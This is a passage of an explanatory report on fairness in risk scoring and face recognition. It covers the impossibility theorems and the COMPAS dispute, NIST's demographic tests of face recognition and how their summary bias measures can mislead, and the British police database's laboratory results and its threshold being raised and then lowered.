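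Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace these conflicts to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They also prove that requiring identical score distributions in both groups conflicts with the other standards when base rates differ. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, analyses the version for decisions, a conflict between flagging equal shares of each group and having equal error rates. He recommends checking for unequal base rates before relying on equal shares.

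### Equal error rates at a single threshold

The theorems do not prove that calibrated scores must give unequal error rates at every common threshold when base rates differ. The two groups below have 1,000 members each, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Group | Members above the threshold | Members below it | Base rate | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 400 at 0.875 | 600 at 0.25 | 50% | 10% | 30% | 87.5% |
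| G | 280 at 0.75 | 720 at 0.125 | 30% | 10% | 30% | 75% |

Every score is calibrated, and the error rates are equal. This is consistent with Chouldechova's result because the predictive values differ, and with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues because the average score of negatives is 0.31 in F and 0.19 in G. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, note that Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2020 that a calibrated score can be compatible with equal error rates in the decisions based on it.

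The equality in this example depends on the choice of threshold. At 0.8, the rates in F are unchanged, but the system flags nobody in G and so misses every positive there. An operator would be unlikely to pick a threshold that equalizes the rates by chance. Still, a vendor cannot cite the theorems as proof that a calibrated score must produce a gap at a particular threshold.

The example also illustrates the main result of Matsui Smola and Smola, that two groups can pass any finite list of fairness checks and still differ. If their data differ at all, some further check will reveal a difference. Unlike the earlier theorems, this result holds even when base rates are equal. But passing every possible check is a very demanding standard, and an operator who cares about false positives at one fixed threshold needs only to measure that rate in each group.

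### How nearly the standards can hold together

Perhaps small departures from equality would be enough to resolve the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem to address this possibility. Suppose all three conditions hold to within a proportion *ε*. Then either the base rates differ by no more than *f*(*ε*), or the average score of positives is at least 1 − *f*(*ε*) in both groups, where

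*f*(*ε*) = √*ε* × the larger of 1 and (3√*ε* + 0.75)

With a tolerance of 1%, *f* is about 0.105. The Broward base rates differ by 12 percentage points, so scores this close to meeting all three conditions would have to average at least 0.895 among the people who reoffended. COMPAS was far less accurate than that. ProPublica reported that it ranked the risk of two randomly chosen defendants correctly about 64% of the time. With a tolerance of 5%, *f* is about 0.32, so this version of the theorem places no limit on groups with base rates of 50% and 30%.

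Elzayn and Goldin replaced this loose bound with an exact equation. It applies to scores that are calibrated over the whole population, whether or not they are calibrated in each group:

miscalibration between groups + imbalance between groups = mean squared error × difference in group share

The first two terms are weighted sums of the scores' departures from the three conditions. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between a score and the true outcome, counted as 0 or 1. The last term is one group's share of all positives minus its share of all negatives. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

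If F and G are the whole population, F contains 62.5% of the positives and 41.7% of the negatives, a difference of 0.208. Multiplying this by the mean squared error of 0.144 gives a budget of about 0.030. Both groups have calibrated scores, so the whole budget goes to unequal average scores. Halving the mean squared error would halve the budget. The budget is zero if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is a special case.

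Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation by training their own models on the COMPAS data. When they penalised a model for giving positives in the two groups different average scores, that difference shrank but miscalibration grew. The model also became less accurate, so the total increased. In an audit, a small total can be misleading because large gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

Matsui Smola and Smola derived a similar limit for yes-or-no decisions, based on the share of positives flagged in a group minus the share of negatives flagged. This difference, multiplied by the gap in the two groups' base rates, cannot exceed the gap in their overall flagging rates plus the larger of the two gaps in their error rates. In F and G the difference is 70% − 10%, or 0.6, and the base rates differ by 0.2, so the other two gaps must add up to at least 0.12. F and G reach this limit exactly, because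 their error rates are equal and the system flags 40% of F and 28% of G.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues argued in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that practitioners rarely need exact equality between groups. They used a grid to count the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value that two groups could have. When the groups had to match exactly on all three measures, there were 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. When each measure could differ by up to 10 percentage points, there were 199,314. With a limit of 5 points, there were many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

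Such a tolerance can still leave a large ratio between false positive rates. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 30%, the predictive values 75% and 70%, and the false negative rates 61% and 56%. By Chouldechova's identity, the false positive rates are 13.0% and 8.1%. All three gaps are within 5 points, but the system is 1.6 times as likely to flag a negative in the first group as in the second. At stricter thresholds, a tolerance of 5 points would allow false positive rates of 4% and 0.1%.

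Bell and colleagues also tested, on 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets, whether an operator could select a given number of people and keep all three measures nearly equal without lowering the predictive value. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates of men and women differed by 3 points, this was possible for every number they tried. For one Ukrainian school exam it was never possible, although the base rates were only 4% for female students and 11% for male students.

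The search used the true outcomes to choose whom to select, so it shows that an acceptable selection exists, but a model that has to predict the outcomes may not find it.

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, suggest minimising the total loss from errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other. This is easier to achieve than exact equality, but it does not limit the gap in false positive rates, so it would not settle ProPublica's complaint about that gap.

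### Changing the assumptions

In recent work, Elzayn and Goldin show that the theorem does not automatically extend to outcomes that vary by degree, such as the cost of a patient's care. In their example, the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the score is 0.25 if the outcome is in the lower half and 0.75 if it is in the upper half. One group makes up 10% of the people in the lower half and 90% of those in the upper half, but within each half the groups have the same distribution of outcomes. The scores are calibrated and balanced for both groups, although they are imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ. This result does not help an operator whose question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a person is on a watchlist.

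The theorems also treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops this assumption and lets people respond to the consequences of classification. It first equalises error rates by adjusting decisions at random, then removes the remaining conflict with predictive parity by changing those consequences. This could work only where the consequences influence the outcome being predicted. Changing what happens after a medical test, for instance, would not alter who already has the disease.

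*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) transforms the data to represent a corrected world in which the fairness standards agree by design. A system trained on such data still makes decisions about people in the actual world, where base rates may still differ between groups, so its error rates there need to be measured separately.

### Gaps that the theorems do not excuse

Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not recommending how to resolve conflicts between the standards. Their result shows that a choice is necessary, but which standard should give way remains a moral question. The result also cannot justify a gap in error rates when the base rates are equal, as in groups C and E, where more informative scores for C could have narrowed the gap.

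The theorems are also a poor defence of unequal false match rates in face recognition, because base rates cannot explain them. Similarity scores are not calibrated, so a vendor would not have to sacrifice calibration to equalise the rates. If software gives higher scores to comparisons within one group, the vendor may be able to reduce the gap with better training data or a better algorithm.

The gap in error rates between groups A and B was also avoidable, despite the theorems, because the groups' scores differed only by a shift of half a unit. Subtracting half a unit from every score in B would equalise both error rates at every threshold, whatever the base rates. If the base rates differed, the predictive values would then differ too, but the operator can weigh that consequence.

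An operator who relies on the impossibility theorems to explain a gap in error rates between groups needs to show that the groups' base rates differ and that either the scores are calibrated or the predictive values are equal. Even then, the operator has to explain the size of the gap.

### Rearrest and reoffending

A common objection to the COMPAS dispute is that both sides measured arrests, while the score is supposed to predict crimes. Chouldechova, who raises this as a key limitation, cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants with no new arrest had probably reoffended. If police also catch one group more often than another, the result is what Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias.

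Suppose 60% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest five in six of the reoffenders in one group but only half of those in the other. The recorded base rates are 50% and 30%, although the true rates are equal. In the second group, 300 of every 1,000 people reoffend without a new arrest, and an auditor counts them as negatives. Any of them the system flags appear as false positives.

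Wu and colleagues describe how such a difference can reinforce itself. Predictive policing software sends more officers to places with recent recorded crime, where they detect more crime, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction.

This objection weakens the evidence on both sides. ProPublica's false positives may include people who did reoffend, and Northpointe's equal predictive values may hide unequal chances of arrest. The objection does not refute the theorems, which hold for any yes-or-no outcome. If the groups' true reoffending rates differ, the conflict also exists when errors are measured against true reoffending. If those rates are equal, the apparent conflict comes from how the justice system records crime, and the remedy is a better measure of the outcome.

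*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica also made an error in constructing its dataset, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated separately among people with the same outcome. But it inflated the predictive values. With the same error rates, correcting the overall reoffending rate would have lowered the overall predictive value from 61% to about 52%.

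## Vendor tests of face recognition at a fixed threshold

Tests of face recognition give unusually clear evidence of how one threshold affects different groups, because testers know whether two labelled photographs show the same person, apart from occasional filing errors. Nobody can be as sure whether a defendant with no new arrest has reoffended. Much of the face recognition evidence comes from NIST, which runs vendors' software on government photographs that the vendors never see.

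### The design of the 2019 study

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms, most of them commercial, from 99 developers. They used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, from four collections that American agencies had built up in their ordinary work:

- mugshots from police forces in the United States
- photographs of people applying for immigration benefits
- photographs from visa applications
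- photographs of travellers at border crossings

The first three collections mostly meet the standards for official portraits. The border photographs often do not, because officers have little time and no control over the surroundings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the others, the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in for race, which is reasonable for the 24 countries they included because those countries have little long-distance immigration.

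NIST ran each algorithm as its developer submitted it, without training it on the test photographs. Buyers also usually use face recognition without adapting it, although some of the submissions were prototypes.

A tester measures a false match rate by comparing photographs of different people, and the result depends heavily on how those people are paired. Most random pairs differ in age, sex or race, so they are easy to tell apart. Grother and colleagues cite a study with the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairs of the same age, sex and race had a false match rate about a hundred times that of random pairs. At that ratio, a rate of one in a million for random pairs would mean about one in 10,000 for people of the same age, sex and race.

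### Why NIST keeps the threshold fixed

In an annex to its study, NIST applies the same threshold to every comparison in every group. It chose the threshold that gave a false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000, on a separate set of mugshot pairs. Using one threshold reflects real use. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, points out that a system usually cannot change its settings according to who is in the photograph.

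Fixing each group's false positive rate, rather than using one threshold for everyone, can hide differences between groups. In the earlier example, a single threshold gave groups A and B false positive rates of 0.80% and 2.8% and miss rates of 28% and 14%. A researcher who holds both false positive rates at 1% is in effect using a threshold of 2.33 for A and 2.83 for B. The system then misses 25% of positives in each group, so the researcher reports no difference.

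El Khiyari and colleagues found better results for men, older people and white people. Grother and colleagues discount the study partly because it compared miss rates at a fixed false match rate. Its best algorithm was also very poor by current standards, missing 6% of true matches while accepting 1% of false ones, and El Khiyari and colleagues did not explain how they had paired different people.

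### Results by race, sex and age

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. The pattern depended on the photographs and the algorithm.

| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshots, by race | Highest for American Indians; raised for African Americans and Asians | Higher for Asians and American Indians; lowest for Black people |
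| Immigration applications, by region of birth | Highest for West Africans, East Africans and East Asians; lowest for Eastern Europeans | Too rare to compare reliably |
| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women, in most algorithms | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Higher for children and elderly people | Often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |

For Black people, the mugshot results showed more false positives and fewer misses, which looks like a shift in scores. For Asians and American Indians, both error rates were higher, which suggests that the scores separated people less well. The evidence for this reading is weak, because the time between two photographs strongly affects misses, and the researchers had not yet checked whether it differed between groups.

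Poor photographs changed how the groups ranked by false negative rate. In the border images, false negatives were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. The mugshots were taken with a set-up that the authorities had designed to work for both dark and light skin.

The study's main result on race did not hold for some algorithms from Chinese developers, which had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. Two charts in a talk by Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, show how completely the result can reverse. Each covers one algorithm at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of 1 in 33,000. The rates below are for pairs of different men aged 20 to 35 from the same country.

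| Country of birth | Innovatrics, 2023 | CloudWalk, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 5,800 |
| China | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 76,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 5,900 |
| Nigeria | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 4,100 |

The Slovak company's software confused young Chinese men with one another about six times as often as young Polish men. CloudWalk's confused young Polish men about 13 times as often as young Chinese men. The most likely explanation is the mix of faces in the training data. Grother and colleagues treat the developer's location as a rough proxy for that mix, but they did not test this explanation or try to identify causes. Still, the reversal rules out the idea that some groups' faces are harder for any software to tell apart. CloudWalk's false match rate also varied among other groups, and was about 1 in 150 for Indian women over 65.

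The most important exception is in database searches, where algorithms from several developers showed no detectable gap in false positive rates between groups. These developers included Idemia, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian, RealNetworks and NEC, whose algorithm was the most accurate in the study on many measures.

Algorithms differ so much that Grother and colleagues do not average their results, which they say would be like averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A police force or airport normally runs one algorithm, so it needs the figures for that one.

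### How NIST reports the gaps now

NIST has continued testing since 2019. It sets a threshold for each one-to-one algorithm that produces an overall false match rate of 0.00003, according to its web page *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025. NIST then divides people into 50 groups, by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, and compares each person only with others in the same group. For every algorithm, it publishes the lowest and highest group rates and the ratio between them. It also compares the rates of East Africans, East Asians and South Asians with those of Eastern Europeans, women with men, and people over 65 with those aged 20 to 35.

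The highest false match rate among groups can be far above the nominal rate. In the Innovatrics chart, the rate was about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The rate for the older Nigerian women was more than 450 times the nominal rate and more than 200 times the rate for young Polish men.

NIST now tests database searches by using 858,098 application photographs to search 727,975 border photographs. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database return a false match 0.2% of the time. It then applies the same threshold to searches for men and women from Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. In the 2019 study, NIST based the search threshold on white men and called the choice arbitrary.

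The gap between groups varies widely among the guide's examples. One algorithm returned a false match in about 40% of searches for East Asian women, about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. With another, the rate for West African women was 19 times the rate for Eastern European women. With a third, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had over three times as many chances to match someone of her own group. Dividing by the number of entries leaves a gap of about 60-fold per comparison.

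### What the summary measures hide

A table with 50 rates per algorithm is hard to read, so NIST also condenses each algorithm's rates into single numbers. NISTIR 8429 (2022) compares ways of doing this. *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, a Biometric Update news article on the draft, reported that bias had fallen as developers worked on it, but that the size of the improvement was hard to measure. The standard ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 now requires two of the measures.

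The first measure is the worst group's rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For five groups, the geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five rates. The geometric mean suits rates that differ by factors of ten or more, because one very high rate raises it much less than it raises an ordinary average. A result of 1 means that all groups have the same rate.

The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is half the average difference between the rates of any two groups, divided by the mean rate. It is 0 if all the rates are equal and approaches 1 if one group has nearly all the errors.

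The invented examples below each have five groups.

| False matches per million pairs | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 100 | 100 | 40 | 0.95 |
| 1, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 100,000 | 100 | 40 | 0.95 |

In the second row, four of the five groups have a rate 100 times the lowest. This algorithm still looks much fairer than the first on both of the standard's measures, because most groups have the high rate. An algorithm that worked well only for Eastern Europeans could therefore score well. The ratio of worst to best shows the gap, but it is the same whether one group is disadvantaged or four.

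The third algorithm makes a thousand times as many errors as the first but scores the same on all three measures, because each measure only compares groups with one another. None of the measures shows which group is worst off or accounts for how many of its members the system will scan.

The geometric mean also fails if any group has no false matches, because one zero makes the whole product zero. Avoiding this takes very large samples. Even a tester who finds no false matches in three million independent pairs can conclude only that the true rate is probably below one in a million. The most useful figure for someone in the affected group is that group's own false match rate at the threshold in use, which the summaries leave out.

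### From one comparison to a database search

The earlier estimate that 1.8% of passers-by would set off a false alert with the Croydon watchlist comes from a simple formula. Suppose each comparison with a different person has a probability FMR of producing a false match, and the database has *N* entries. One comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all *N* avoid one with probability (1 − FMR)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance of at least one false match, the false positive identification rate or FPIR, is therefore:

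FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)<sup>*N*</sup>

When *N* × FMR is small, this is close to *N* × FMR. The table applies the formula to two groups, one with a false match rate ten times the other's.

| Entries in the database | FMR of 0.000001 | FMR of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

With 100,000 entries, a difference too small to notice in a single comparison becomes a gap of more than 50 percentage points. But the ratio between the groups' rates falls from 10 to 6.6, and then to 1.6 with a million entries, because no rate can exceed 100%. A larger database increases the number of people who suffer false matches, while the ratio between the groups stays the same or falls.

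The formula assumes that every entry is equally likely to match. In NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, the institute extends it to databases with a mix of groups. The approximate rate for group *i* is

FPIR<sub>*i*</sub> = FMR<sub>*i*1</sub> × *n*<sub>1</sub> + FMR<sub>*i*2</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> + …

where *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of entries from group 1, and FMR<sub>*i*1</sub> is the rate at which members of group *i* falsely match members of group 1. In NIST's example of a search algorithm, false matches across groups were generally at least ten times rarer than matches within a group, so the terms for people like oneself usually dominate.

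The composition of a watchlist can make false matches more common for one group than another, even when the software is equally accurate for both. Suppose two groups each have a false match rate of one in a million within the group and none across groups. If a watchlist of 10,000 people contains 8,000 from the first group and 2,000 from the second, the false match rate per search is 0.8% for the first group and 0.2% for the second. The number of false alerts also depends on how many people from each group walk past the cameras.

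Differences in false match rates between groups can also outweigh the makeup of the database. In another NIST example, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software's false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men. Among people who are not in the database, a search returns a false match for about 18% of women and 0.8% of men.

According to NIST, most search algorithms work in this way, but a significant minority do not. Some compare the face with the whole database and then rescale the scores, so that a high score can be lowered if the same face also scores fairly high against many other entries. Others arrange the database so that a search never makes all *N* comparisons. Some of these algorithms, whose rate per search barely changes with the size of the database, also reduce the differences between groups. The formula overstates the problem for them,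 and only a test of actual searches will give the right rates.

Rescaling adjusts each search individually, without anyone recording the person's race or sex. This shows that a gap between groups at a fixed threshold is avoidable in face searches.

### The industry's reply

The Security Industry Association, a trade body, replied in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that the 2019 study had found smaller differences between groups in more accurate algorithms, and that an algorithm can be highly accurate even if its error rates are unequal. It listed current suppliers to the FBI and US Customs and Border Protection among the strong performers. A paper by the Security Industry Association (2020) cites an article by Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro whose title describes the best algorithms as "neither racist nor sexist".

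The case has become stronger since then because accuracy has improved so much. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia and a 2025 one from Paravision both gave scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. Operators can use this accuracy to set stricter thresholds. *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a Biometric Update article on a 2026 update of NIST's rankings, reports that the algorithm in 112th place on border photographs missed only 1.08% of true matches at an overall false match rate of one in a million. That threshold is about 30 times as strict as the one in NIST's group tables. An operator could therefore make false matches rare for everybody while missing few true matches, even if a gap between groups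 remained.

For one-to-one checks, this is a good argument. A phone or an airport gate makes a false match only when an impostor tries to use it, which seldom happens. Even a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 for the worst-off group would lead to very few errors, although its members would have weaker protection against a thief who resembled them.

The objection that false match rates are tiny is much weaker for searches, where nearly everyone the system scans is absent from the database and each scan can involve thousands of comparisons. NIST makes this point with the example of a casino that has a list of 500 known cheats and 10,000 visitors a day. A false match rate of one in a million produces about five false alerts a day. If the rate for the casino's visitors were really one in 100,000, there would be about 50.

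Higher accuracy shrinks the gaps between groups in false negatives. If an algorithm misses 0.5% of true matches overall, large groups cannot have miss rates far above that. This does not hold for false positives, because NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall false match rate. A better algorithm then misses fewer true matches but produces just as many false ones, which can still fall unevenly across groups. Grother used the CloudWalk algorithm as an example when asking whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased. Its false match rates for Chinese and Indian men of the same age differed by a factor of more than 20.

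Rankings can mislead buyers for the same reason. Biometric Update reported the 2026 results as miss rates at one overall false match rate. An algorithm could top such a list while falsely matching people in one group far more often than in another. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that vendors' main incentive in NIST's tests was to reduce overall misses.

Vendors' own statements may be more relevant but still incomplete. In *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind*, Paravision claims the lowest worst-case false match rate in the world in NIST's June 2023 test. Vendors should compete on this rate because it measures errors for the worst-off group at the common threshold. But a buyer can't infer from a first-place ranking how high the rate is, and the result applies to the version of the software tested.

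The industry's strongest point is that some search algorithms have no detectable gap, but this also makes the gaps in other products harder to excuse. A buyer who chooses an algorithm with a 200-fold gap when another has a threefold gap cannot blame the technology in general. Grother and colleagues observe that nobody has formally specified how large a gap would be tolerable in any biometric application, so the buyer has to decide that too. NIST's advice includes avoiding algorithms with large gaps and raising the threshold to suit the worst-off group.

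### What good photographs cannot show

Critics have also argued that the photographs in NIST's tests are too good to represent real conditions. NIST replies that the gap in false positives does not depend on poor images, because it appears even with well-lit frontal portraits. It says these errors arise mainly from real resemblance between faces, and that one group's scores can be higher because the training data contained too few of its members.

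This reply addresses the suggestion that better cameras would remove the gap, but it doesn't show how large the gap is on a street or in a shop. According to NIST, poor photographs can widen or narrow the gap, depending on the algorithm. The 2019 study used no images from video surveillance. In 2026, Grother warned that very small images, such as a face of 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high scores between different people. False match rates can also rise when people turn their heads away from the camera. A threshold tuned on portraits may therefore produce many more false positives for every group in video than the test predicted.

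A camera that underexposes dark skin, or that tall people have to look down at, can produce poor images and so raise the false negative rate for those people, even when the matching software works equally well for everyone. Tests that use portraits cannot detect this, because the photographer has already corrected the exposure and camera angle.

NIST's country-of-birth categories do not identify the ethnic groups within a country, so results for people born in Nigeria or Poland may not apply to Black and white residents of London, who may differ in age, migration history and the quality of their photographs on file. Grother and colleagues also did not measure skin tone. An operator needs to test its own algorithm, threshold and watchlist on the kind of images it uses, as a British laboratory has done for the police, and then record how the system performs in public use.

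## What police and shop deployments of face recognition show

British police can compare a picture of a suspect, such as a still from a security camera, with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns the photographs that score highest for similarity, and police can also set a minimum score, or threshold. This deployment is unusually well documented because a laboratory has measured the software's errors for each group at several thresholds, and police chiefs have raised and lowered the threshold in real use.

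### The laboratory test of the Police National Database

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested this software, made by the company Cognitec, for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets: 168 white, 111 Black, 98 Asian, and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The pictures included custody-style portraits, snapshots taken on a phone or digital camera, and selfies. The database held about 180,000 Metropolitan Police custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white women and men.

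The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's portrait in the database and 3,914 without it. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also returns a list of strangers whenever the person is absent. The table shows the results with a threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
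|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.9, no search returned a wrong person, but the software found only 86.9% of Black volunteers, compared with 91.3% of white volunteers and 97.9% of Asian volunteers. The rate was lowest for Black men, at 83.0%. At 0.8, it found at least 98.6% of the women and of the men in each ethnic group, but nearly one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else. The threshold therefore determines which group does worst as well as how many errors there are.

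The 5.5% false positive rate for Black volunteers at a threshold of 0.8 combines a rate of 9.9% for women with one of 0.4% for men. Among Asian volunteers, the rate was 3.0% for women and 5.3% for men, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate at 0.8 was also higher for volunteers in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

Asian volunteers had more false positives and fewer misses than white volunteers, which looks like an upward shift in their scores. Black women had far more false positives than white women, but the software found the two groups about equally often. This suggests that the scores separate Black women from one another less well than they separate white women.

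A stricter threshold also increased the ratio between groups' false positive rates, as expected when scores follow bell curves. Black women had 4.8 times the false positive rate of white women at 0.7, 12 times at 0.75 and nearly 100 times at 0.8. The last ratio is very imprecise because the standard error of the white women's rate is as large as the rate itself, as happens when a single volunteer accounts for all the false positives. The gap between white volunteers and the others at 0.8 is still statistically significant.

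The laboratory counts a system as equitable if groups do not differ, if the difference is not statistically significant, or if it makes no practical difference to the people concerned. The second criterion is too lenient when few people are tested. At a threshold of 0.85, the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, and the laboratory judged the variation too small to be significant. With only 60 Black women in the sample, a significance test could easily miss a real gap.

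### From the laboratory to the real database

The real database has over 100 times as many photographs as the test database. If every comparison were independent, a false positive rate of 0.2% with 180,000 photographs would become about 19% with 19 million. The laboratory did not test a database that large, and some search software rescales its scores to prevent this increase, so 19% is only an indication of how far the results at a given threshold could move. The volunteers' photographs were also sharp, with faces about 200 pixels from eye to eye. The laboratory notes that poorer images can shift the scores enough to require a different threshold.

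The mix of people in the database also affects each group's false positive rate, because most false matches are with someone of the same sex and ethnicity. The test used about 30,000 photographs of Black women and 30,000 of white men. In the arrest figures the laboratory cites, Black women account for about 1% and white men for 69%. If the real database had that mix, it would contain about 190,000 photographs of Black women, six times as many as the test, and about 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. White men's false positive rate would then grow much more than Black women's. The ratio between the groups in real searches may therefore be smaller than in the test, though both rates could be higher.

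Computer Weekly reports that in 2023 Fraser Sampson, then biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, estimated that police probably held several million custody images unlawfully. Anyone whose photograph stays in the database can appear in a search, even if they were never convicted.

### Who gets searched

When police search a database of custody photographs, a false positive harms the person whose photograph the software returns. The laboratory therefore asked which groups' photographs would appear most often as false matches, and found that this depended heavily on whose faces police searched for.

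At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 37% of the top-ranked false matches if police searched equally for all six combinations of sex and ethnicity, but 9% if they searched in proportion to arrests. Black men would make up 5% of these matches if searches were in proportion to the population of England and Wales, and 16% if they were in proportion to arrests. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

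That conclusion does not rule out a fault in the algorithm. The table compares each group's share of arrests, and therefore of searches, with its share of the false matches that the laboratory calculated.

| Group | Share of searches | Share of false matches, no threshold | Share of false matches, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
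| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |

With a threshold of 0.7, Asian men make up 7% of the people police search for but 27% of the false matches. White men make up 69% of the searches and 29% of the false matches. Part of the imbalance comes from the test database, which contained equal numbers from each group and so had unusually few white men to match. Applying the threshold widens the imbalance, but it also reduces false matches for every group.

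The demographic mix of searches probably differs from that of national arrests. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, the Metropolitan Police made 31,078 searches of the database in 2023–24, compared with 5,290 by Greater Manchester Police and 3,813 by Police Scotland. London's population, which is much more diverse than the country's, therefore strongly influences who appears in the results.

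### A threshold raised and lowered again

Police have been able to search faces in the national database since 2014, and the Home Office updated the algorithm in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report later findings about its accuracy in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces. Home Office tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before, but more false positives for women than for men. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under.

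The council ordered forces to raise the threshold, then reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. In its documents, the council acknowledges that the higher threshold significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex, but also describes the damage to operations as significant.

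A possible match can be the wrong person, so the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how much useful information police lost. Suppose that the software performed the same on police pictures as on the laboratory's, and that the stricter threshold was 0.9. In the laboratory, that setting produced no false positives and found 91.9% of the people who were in the database, so a match rate of 14% would mean that about 15 in every 100 searches were for someone in the database. At the looser threshold, about 41 of the 56 searches with a result would have returned only wrong people. Of the 42 leads that police lost, about one would have been correct.

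However, real pictures are worse than the laboratory's. A blurred still of the right person may score below a strict threshold, so the forces may have lost many correct leads too. The 56% and 14% that forces cited in their argument count correct and incorrect leads together. To settle the question, someone would have to take the searches that returned a result only at the looser threshold and count how many had found the right person.

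The police case for a loose threshold is reasonable in principle. If an officer checks each result, a wrong match wastes a few minutes, while a missed one may leave a violent offender free. But this argument depends on reliable checking, and it leaves out the innocent people who are questioned when the checking fails. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, asked whether face recognition is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias, and called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

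The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, so outsiders cannot tell which of the laboratory's results come closest to the system in operation. The laboratory found no false positives at a threshold of 0.9, but at 0.7 it found them in a third of searches.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner, said that the office had found out only the week before.

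### Human review and the new algorithm

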